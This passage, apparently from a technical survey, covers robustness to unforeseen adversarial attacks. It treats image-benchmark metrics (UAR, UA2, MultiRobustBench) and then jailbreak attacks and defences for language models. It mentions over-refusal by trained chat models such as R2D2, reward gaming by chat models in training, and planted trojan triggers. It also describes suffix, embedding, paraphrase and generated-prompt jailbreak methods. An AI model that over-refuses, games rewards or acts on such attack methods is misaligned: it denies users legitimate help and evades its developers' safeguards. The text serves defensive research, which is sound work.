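| Network's accuracy | 80 | 72 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 227 |

The UAR is 100 × 227/402.3, or 56.4. This network is nearly as accurate as a specialist at the two smallest strengths, but at a strength of 8 it has only a seventh of the specialist's accuracy.

Adding up the accuracies before dividing keeps the score stable. Against the strongest JPEG attack, even the specialist has only 1.1% accuracy, so a network that fails completely there loses just 0.3 points of UAR. If the formula averaged six separate ratios, the same failure could lower the score by almost 17 points.

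A score of 100 is hard to reach because the ATA values at different strengths can come from different specialists. Even the best L∞-trained ResNet-50 had a UAR of 89.1 against L∞ attacks. A larger network could exceed 100 because the researchers recommend using the ResNet-50 ATA values for every architecture.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. It leaves out L∞ and L2, which developers commonly use in training. The fog attack optimizes the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog patterns, and the snow attack optimizes the intensity and direction of the flakes. Light snow optimized this way exposes a network's weaknesses better than heavy random snow.

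The researchers set the range of strengths for each attack much as in the five-attack grid described earlier. From that range, they chose the six strengths whose ATA values best matched those of the L∞ attack. The match is rough, since ATA at the highest strength is 64.7% for fog and 1.1% for JPEG.

### What the first study found

The researchers adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks, and tested them against all eight. The training also followed the same procedure as in that grid. An undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0. The table gives the results for L∞ and L2 training, with limits on the 0-to-255 scale:

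| L∞ limit | Unaltered | UAR for L∞ | mUAR | L2 limit | Unaltered | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 150 | 86.6 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 | 300 | 85.9 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 600 | 84.7 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 1,200 | 82.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 50.7 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 4,800 | 68.3 | 50.5 |

As the limit grows in L∞ training, mUAR peaks at 42.3 and then falls to 31.8, while robustness to L∞ attacks mostly keeps rising. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would pick the limit of 16, although a limit of 4 protects better against the held-out attacks and gives higher clean accuracy.

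L2 training does better than L∞ training, and not only because it sacrifices more accuracy on unaltered images. With a perturbation limit of 1,200, it beats every L∞-trained network in mUAR while classifying 82.3% of unaltered images correctly. It substantially improves robustness against every held-out attack except fog. Even so, the best mUAR is 50.7, while networks trained against a particular attack score above 80 on that attack.

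Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together raised the best mUAR only to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Other combinations reduced robustness. For example, a network trained on warps of strength 8 had a UAR of 91 against warping, but adding L∞ changes of up to 16 to its training reduced this to 43.

The researchers also tested ordinary ImageNet networks, restricting their answers to the 100 classes in the test. AugMix, the augmentation method described earlier, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores remain well below those from L2 adversarial training, but neither method reduces clean accuracy.

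### The 2023 rebuild

For the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues collected nineteen gradient-based attacks outside the Lp norms. Each is a differentiable function A that alters an image x according to adjustable settings δ, which gives the perturbation set

$$S(x)=\{\,A(x,\delta):\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\,\}$$

PGD searches over δ instead of over the pixels. The wood attack, for example, overlays concentric rings that resemble wood grain and adjusts the sine waves that produce them. Eight core attacks count towards the score:

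- **Wood** overlays the rings.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **Kaleidoscope** adds coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and edges.
- **Pixel** averages the colours within square blocks, as if the image had a lower resolution.
- **JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor** are versions of the attacks in the 2019 benchmark.

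The other eleven attacks, which include prison bars, polka dots and whirlpools, are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Keeping them separate lets developers tune a defence without using the test attacks.

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is simply the average accuracy over the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Each attack has a low, medium and high strength, and the main score uses the medium one. UA2 is a plain percentage that isn't divided by a specialist's accuracy, so it can be computed without specialists. However, a low score may mean either a weak network or a hard set of attacks.

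People can still recognize most of the altered images. In a multiple-choice test, human raters correctly labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and 16% of its images were judged corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the errors that networks make on glitch images may therefore be due to real damage to the image.

The table gives results on full ImageNet, with four of the eight core attacks shown separately:

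| Network | Unaltered | L∞, 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 | 27.7 |
| Vision transformer, L∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt, L∞ training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 19.2 |
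| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection, has the highest UA2 without any adversarial training. Its strengths differ from those of the L∞-trained transformer, which handles JPEG and snow much better but fails on most images with added polygons. ConvNeXt-V2 has no L∞ robustness in this test but a higher UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. So L∞ accuracy predicts UA2 poorly when the networks differ in design and pre-training.

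### Is DINOv2 really robust?

DINOv2's L∞ accuracy is above zero only because the attack was weak. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced ordinary PGD with two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Even the PGD results alone suggested that PGD was probably failing to find damaging changes to DINOv2's inputs, since raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%. The same increase lowered the trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.8% to 23.9%.

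The core attacks also use PGD, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't rerun them with a stronger search, so the 27.7% may be too high for the same reason. DINOv2's lead of 1.9 points over the L∞-trained transformer is therefore weak evidence that large-scale pre-training can replace adversarial training. The rise from 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 is larger, but stronger attacks could reduce that too.

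### Optimized attacks and random versions

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks without optimization, which makes them resemble common corruptions:

| ResNet-50 training | Random versions | Optimized attacks (UA2) | mCE on ImageNet-C, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| L∞ attacks | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |
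| L2 attacks | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |

In the table, adversarial training makes networks less accurate on the random versions of the attacks and more accurate on the optimized ones. Part of the loss on the random versions comes from clean accuracy, which is about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's. A benchmark for unforeseen attacks has to optimize them, because a ranking based on random fog or snow would put the adversarially trained networks last.

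AugMix looks much less useful here than under mUAR, where it added ten points. One likely reason is that mUAR includes weak versions of each attack, and a network without adversarial training can keep some accuracy against those.

### Which training methods raise UA2

Several methods beat ordinary adversarial training on the benchmark, though some of the comparisons overstate the gain. On the CIFAR-10 version, meta noise generation, which adds noise from a learned generator to the random-norm training (SAT) described earlier, reached a UA2 of 51.1%. The main text compares this with 21.4% for the "best" Lp-trained network, which was L2-trained. An L∞-trained network in the full results reached 39.8%, so the real gain is 11.3 points.

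More training data can achieve as much. Plain L∞ training reached 51.5% with a training set about a thousand times larger, generated by a diffusion model. Its clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 88.9% for the network trained with meta noise generation.

Adding PixMix, a data augmentation method, to L∞ training raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy by two points. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of 15.0%.

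On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT, which trains within an LPIPS limit, had a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for L2 training. Adding variation regularization to PAT raised UA2 to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. PAT's advantage over L2 training is much smaller here than in the original PAT paper, where PAT more than doubled union accuracy on the same kind of images. The difference may come from the new attacks, the stronger L2 network used for comparison, or the use of average accuracy instead of union accuracy.

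### MultiRobustBench and knowledge sets

Most benchmarks that cover several attacks test each at only one or a few strengths. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types are L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, elastic, recolouring, two JPEG attacks and attacks within an LPIPS limit.

They describe the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. K is the set of attacks that may occur at test time, and the knowledge set K_learner is the set that the defender can use to design and train the model. There are three cases:

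| Case | Relation between the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | K_learner equals K | Training and testing on the same three Lp balls |
| Partial knowledge | The sets overlap | Training on L2 and testing on L2 and warping |
| No knowledge | The sets have nothing in common | Training on faint noise and testing on visible patches |

The defender wins if the model's error on K is at most γ times the lowest error any allowed model could achieve, where γ is set in advance. This way, a defender isn't penalized for failing on attacks that no allowed model could resist.

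The same idea underlies the benchmark's main score, the competitiveness ratio (CR). For each attack P, it divides the model's accuracy by acc*(P), the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The results then give an average score and a worst-case score:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

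Here h is the model. Suppose specialists reach 80% against one attack and 20% against another. Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different ratios:

| Model | First attack | Second attack | Average accuracy | CR average | CR worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 75 | 75 |
| B | 72% | 3% | 37.5% | 52.5 | 15 |

CR divides a model's accuracy by the specialist's at each attack strength, whereas UAR sums the accuracies over all strengths before dividing. Severe attacks therefore count as much as mild ones in CR, even when specialists do badly against them. This removes a bias towards mild attacks, but it can also make small differences between low accuracies look important.

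### Good averages and almost no worst-case robustness

The benchmark ranks defences separately by average and worst-case CR. These were the top three in each ranking:

| Ranking | Defence | Unaltered | Cases used in training | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Meta noise generation, extra data | 88.9 | 16 of 181 | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 training, a million synthetic images | 91.8 | 5 of 181 | 65.44 |
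| Average | Meta noise generation | 81.5 | 16 of 181 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | PAT with variation regularization | 72.5 | 21 of 181 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | PAT | 71.6 | 21 of 181 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularization | 72.1 | 1 of 181 | 2.47 |

The 181 cases are the 180 attacks plus unaltered images. The defence that does best on average has about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy, but every defence has almost no accuracy against at least one attack.

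Dai and colleagues conclude that all 16 models do worse than random guessing in the worst case. The best worst-case CR among them is 3.30. Because a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, some attack leaves even that model with at most 3.3% accuracy, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A program that labelled every image "cat" would also have 10% accuracy under every attack, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10, three times the best defence's score. Such a program would be useless, so worst-case CR has to be read alongside clean accuracy.

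Warping attacks are the hardest to defend against. Across attack strengths, no model averaged above 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv. In further tests with PAT, longer training generally raised average CR but lowered worst-case CR, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images greatly improved average CR but barely changed worst-case CR. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on.

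### Measuring sudden drops

A good defence should also lose accuracy gradually as attacks move away from those it knows. MultiRobustBench measures this with the stability constant (SC):

$$\mathrm{SC}=\max\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

P₁ is an attack in the knowledge set, P₂ is any other test attack, and s is a specialist's error rate, used as a measure of difficulty. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulty differs by at most three percentage points. A lower SC is better.

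SC is unstable because its denominator can be tiny. If a model's accuracy differs by 50 points between two attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.01 points, its SC is 5,000, but it would be 500 if the difficulties differed by 0.1 points. PAT's SC of 5,823 isn't comparable to manifold regularization's 1.75, because manifold regularization trains on no attacks, so its knowledge set contains only unaltered images. Its SC covers only attacks so weak that a specialist performs almost as well on them as on unaltered images.

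### The case for and against averages

Average accuracy is the right score if the attacker picks from the list of attacks at random. The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA explicitly assumes this by defining unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution of attacks, with equal weight on each core attack. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

UA2 can be far higher than a model's accuracy against such an attacker. The L2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.9%, but its accuracy under the kaleidoscope attack alone is 0.3%, so its union accuracy over the eight core attacks can't exceed that. By the same reasoning, union accuracy is at most 14.2% for DINOv2 and 8.1% for the L∞-trained transformer. Even MultiRobustBench's worst-case score understates the danger, since it is based on the most damaging attack for the whole test set rather than for each image.

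Averages are still useful for tracking progress. When every defence scores between 0 and 3.3, a worst-case ranking depends on tiny differences and hides improvements against most attacks. One unreasonable attack can also decide the result. Dai and colleagues point out that if the best possible model can only guess against some attack, every model's union accuracy will be near or below the guessing rate. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy corrects for this, but it doesn't reduce the number of images the attack succeeds on.

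### Choosing the attacks and strengths

An average also depends on how many similar attacks the list contains. In MultiRobustBench, a third of the attacks are Lp attacks, and two of the other types warp the image. The leading defence trained on 16 of the 181 cases, but these come from three of the nine attack types. The benchmark counts stronger attacks of the same types as unseen. A good score therefore partly reflects transfer to larger changes in a norm used in training, which is easier than transfer to a new kind of change.

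The strength of the attacks matters as much. MultiRobustBench raises the L∞ limit to 0.1, about 25/255, which is roughly the size that reliably misled people in the work cited earlier. It raises the L2 limit to 2.5, five times the usual radius. The worst-case scores give full weight to failures at these limits, so a model with useful protection against smaller changes can score near zero. The paper calls this a failure against "imperceptible" attacks, which goes too far.

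In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed scoring models across the whole range of attack strengths. Their Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve of accuracy against perturbation size, divided by the area for an ideal defence that handles each image as well as whichever tested model does best on it. This avoids choosing a single strength, but a model's score can change when new models are added to the comparison.

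They also ranked the models separately under each norm, and a model's rank under one norm did little to predict its rank under another. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 under L∞ was 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A model trained on L1 attacks ranked first under L1 and third under L2 but 16th under L∞. Their tests cover only norm-limited changes, so they don't show how these models would rank against fog or warping.

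Every score is also reliable only if the attacks work properly. AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), tests attacks by comparing each one's result with the best that any attack has found on the same model. This check would be especially useful for ImageNet-UA, because stronger attacks lowered DINOv2's L∞ accuracy. Both ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench use mainly gradient-based attacks. MultiRobustBench therefore excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimization while classifying, which rules out most of the image-cleaning methods in the previous section.

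### When the held-out attacks become familiar

A published attack remains unforeseen only until developers use it. The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA advises against training on its six attacks, and the 2023 version forbids training on the test attacks, but developers can still read the code or repeatedly check the score while tuning a defence. Repeated tuning could raise the score without improving protection against new attacks.

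Wang and colleagues have since fine-tuned networks on attacks from ImageNet-UA. Of their 21 training attacks, 17 have the same names as attacks in the 2023 benchmark, including all eight core attacks. This is legitimate for studying robustness to known attacks, but a UA2 score for those networks would not measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

Both benchmarks still influence research. Wang and colleagues' paper, which uses the ImageNet-UA attacks, appeared at a conference in November 2026. *Auto-ART* ranks worst-case robustness to many attacks as the most important of five research gaps, based largely on the MultiRobustBench results.

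Croce and colleagues faced a similar problem with RobustBench, where defences might become tuned to AutoAttack. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed by outside researchers for a particular defence, especially when AutoAttack seems to overestimate that defence's robustness. A benchmark for unforeseen attacks could likewise add new attack types after developers submit their models. Older scores would then not be comparable with new ones unless someone reran the earlier models, which takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues limited their leaderboard to CIFAR-10 partly because running 180 attacks on large ImageNet models would take too much.

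## Language models and other text models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change it by a small amount such as 8/255, so text has no natural norm ball. Researchers have instead used several perturbation sets, and training on one often gives little protection against another.

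### What replaces the norm ball

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, contrast two perturbation sets. In one, the attacker adds m freely chosen tokens to the end of a prompt x:

$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{\,x;s\;:\;s\in\mathcal V^m\,\}$$

Here 𝒱 is the vocabulary and the semicolon joins two pieces of text. With 32,000 tokens and m = 10, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible suffixes, so searching for a good one takes a lot of computation.

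The other set uses embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. The attacker may shift the embedding E(vᵢ) of every token by up to ε:

$$T_{\text{emb}}(x)=\{\,E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n\;:\;\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Perturbing a model's input embeddings instead of its text allows training to use a norm ball and PGD, as with images, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any text. Other attacks misspell or swap words, insert unrelated sentences, or paraphrase the whole prompt. Training can also perturb a model's hidden activations, although an ordinary user can't do this directly.

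The attacker's goal can differ too. Someone attacking a chat model usually wants a harmful answer that the developers trained the model to refuse, and prompts that get such an answer are called jailbreaks. An altered image must keep its true label, but Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, treat the prompt as a trigger whose meaning can change. This leaves no obvious limit on the perturbation set.

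### Swapped tokens and inserted sentences

Failure is easier to define for models that score text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers during its training. Most of the attacks in the paper succeed if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. The sentence attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text, succeeds if the text's score rises at all.

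They compared five kinds of training, each at several strengths. Three used simple character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, or inserted text. The fourth ran one PGD step on the embeddings, and the fifth penalized different scores for a text and its paraphrase. The table gives the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, where a positive number means that stronger training went with greater robustness:

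| Model and attack | Simple edits | Token swaps | Embeddings | Inserted text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker, gradient-guided swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker, natural-looking swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker, inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker, inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
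| Reward model, simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model, gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model, natural-looking swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model, inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Protection carries over well between edits and swaps but poorly from either to inserted text. Embedding training doesn't reliably protect against inserted text either, although it did help retrievers against inserted sentences (0.58). Training rerankers on inserted text gives almost no protection against swaps. For reward models, however, training on inserted text helps against swaps more than embedding training does.

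The attack results at medium training strength show a similar pattern and also give the size of the effect, which a correlation doesn't. Inserted sentences raised an ordinary reranker's score in 21.1% of cases. The figure was 21.8% after training on token swaps, 20.1% after embedding training and 0.2% after training on inserted text. But training on inserted text made the reranker slightly easier to fool with gradient-guided swaps, which needed 52 steps on average instead of 62. For reward models, it raised the number of steps from 94 to 142.

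Combining every method except paraphrasing gave the broadest protection. It reduced the success rate of inserted sentences against rerankers to 0.3% and raised the average number of swap steps an attack took to 151. But attackers who were allowed 512 steps still succeeded 94.5% of the time against rerankers and 64.7% against reward models.

Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chat models. A chat model in training acts somewhat like an attacker, because it can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the chat models trained with robust reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with ordinary ones in 39% to 43%. The advantage is small, but the reward models had not been trained against this form of pressure.

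### Moving the same attack

Protection can depend on where in the text the attacker inserts tokens. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against optimized suffixes. Models of every size were also protected against a weaker suffix attack. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected, though this test used only one training run per model because it required a lot of computation.

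*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a spam filter trained only on inserted and invisible characters with one trained on the full range of attacks. The narrowly trained filter was at most 2.3 points behind on five held-out attacks similar to those it was trained on, but 4.0 points behind on reordered text and 19.8 points behind on look-alike characters from other alphabets.

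### Training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on embeddings protects chat models against attacks made of real text. For each harmful request x, their method (CAT) takes ten gradient steps to find a shift δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ more likely. It then minimizes

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where y is a refusal, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. The last term discourages the model from refusing everything.

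Fine-tuning with the embedding attack made all the tested models more robust to text attacks on average, while fine-tuning without it gave no gain. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request still often worked on two of the models. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the method needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimized suffixes.

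They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, so this is weak evidence that one kind of robustness predicts the other. Training also made the models sensitive to the style of the harmful requests, most of which were commands. In informal tests, the trained models refused commands but answered the same requests when they were worded politely.

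*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) has since proved a robustness bound for adversarial training in embedding space. It also tested a modified version of this training against four attacks that add a suffix to the prompt and two that rewrite the prompt.

### Training on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it against failures for which they had no examples. An input can cause a failure only through the activations it produces. If later layers represent concepts more compactly than the raw text does, a small change to their activations might trigger a failure that would take a long search to find with real inputs.

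The method splits the network into early layers f and later layers g, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, except that PGD changes the activations f(xᵢ) instead of the input. It also keeps every activation within the range seen in the current batch.

Some of these activations can't arise from any real input, so the model may spend capacity defending against impossible cases.

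Casper and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 18 held-out attacks from the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy, while most versions of the network saved during Lp training were less robust to these attacks than the network was before that training. LAT's advantage was much smaller for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. On held-out adversarial texts written by people, LAT improved the overall trade-off by only 1.1% more than embedding training did.

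Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output, and then trained the models on clean data. With one dataset, LAT removed trojans from a chat model better than embedding training did, but with another it did worse. Some runs of both methods made the trojans harder to remove. The results depend on which layer LAT perturbs. They did not test jailbreaks.

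*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a later version that steers the activations towards a specific harmful answer and trains the model to give a harmless one instead. This method became a standard comparison in later jailbreak tests.

### Chat models against held-out jailbreaks

*MixAT* (2025) compares chat models trained on different perturbation sets. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Zephyr-7B, so lower is better. The "harmless" column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered, so higher is better there. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of seven attacks succeeded.

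| Trained on | Harmless | Paraphrase | Rewriting by a model | Suffix | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.8 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 33.6 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 50.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 |
| Activations (LAT) | 93.2 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrases | 94.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
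| Embeddings around paraphrases (MixAT) | 74.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Training against either adversarial suffixes or paraphrases protects a model from that kind of attack but not the other. MixAT paraphrases each request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. This works better than either technique alone, including against attacks that were not used in training. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

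MixAT's results also conflict with those of Xhonneux and colleagues on how well embedding training transfers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacks in which a model rewrites the request succeeded on 10% of requests against their embedding-trained Zephyr and 40% against R2D2. MixAT tested the published versions of both models and found rates of 42.5% for Zephyr and 7.5% for R2D2. Measured transfer to an attack can evidently depend on how the tester runs it.

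Hu and colleagues then added an attack that breaks MixAT too. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. Their defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on such prompts and perturbs their embeddings. These are success rates on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B:

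| Trained on | Suffix | Rewriting by a model | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Activations (LAT) | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Generated prompts and embeddings (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

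In the paper that introduced MixAT, attacks broke the version with suffixes on only 15% of requests, using the same base model. The requests and scoring differ between the two tests, but most of the increase to 77% comes from the new attack.

Hu and colleagues explain the gap by separating two sources of error. Embedding attacks find bad changes close to each training prompt, but the training prompts cover only a small part of the ways people can make a request. Increasing the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 reduced the new attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

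However, the same method generated both these prompts and DAT's training data, so they are not a held-out attack for DAT. On the other attacks in the table, DAT does no better overall than MixAT. Its lower worst-case figure is therefore mainly evidence that training on this new attack protects against it, not that DAT would resist a new attack it was not trained on.

### Covering more kinds of harmful answer

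Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier latent methods transfer poorly because they push the model towards only one kind of harmful answer at a time. Their method adds many different directions to the activations of an early layer. It measures the average shift c_k that each direction causes in a deeper layer, and adjusts the directions to maximize the nuclear norm of all the shifts together:

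$$\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\|_*\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|_2$$

For shifts of given lengths, the score is highest when they are at right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles and 1.41 if they are identical, so the method favours directions with different effects. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions.

Training used only direct requests, so all seven attacks in the test were held out. The table shows the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers for three of them:

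| Training | Suffix | Other languages | Requests disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Four earlier latent methods | 4.0–6.9 | 5.6–6.4 | 18.9–20.2 |
| Diverse directions | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The earlier methods transferred well to other languages but hardly at all to code. The new method improved on both, though it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5.6% to 12.5%.

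Chen and colleagues credit the diversity of the directions, since 64 dissimilar ones worked as well as all 512. They did not test 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, which might have worked just as well. They also acknowledge that adding directions to activations explores only changes near the model's normal state.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains models on abstract personality traits instead of a list of harms. It reports robustness comparable to latent adversarial training with about a thousandth of the training examples.

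### How far the comparison with images goes

As with image models, adversarial training protects text models best against attacks similar to those used in training, and a new kind of attack can reveal that a model is much weaker than earlier tests suggested. Training on several perturbation sets helps both kinds of model.

The containment of one norm ball in another explained part of the transfer between norms, but containment can't explain the transfer from embedding attacks to suffix attacks. The embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues change existing tokens and never add any, so they don't include suffix attacks at any radius. Training on them still reduced the success rate of suffix attacks against Zephyr from 85% to 12.5%.

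Jailbreak scores can also overstate robustness, because a chat model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Image classifiers are less prone to this problem, since one that always gives the same answer is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. R2D2 answered only a third of harmless requests in the MixAT tests, so some of its apparent robustness probably comes from refusing too much.

Text scoring models don't have that option. Adversarial training usually reduces ordinary performance with images, but it doesn't have to with these models. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, the combined training raised the rerankers' average search quality from 61.5 to 62.4 but lowered the reward models' accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.
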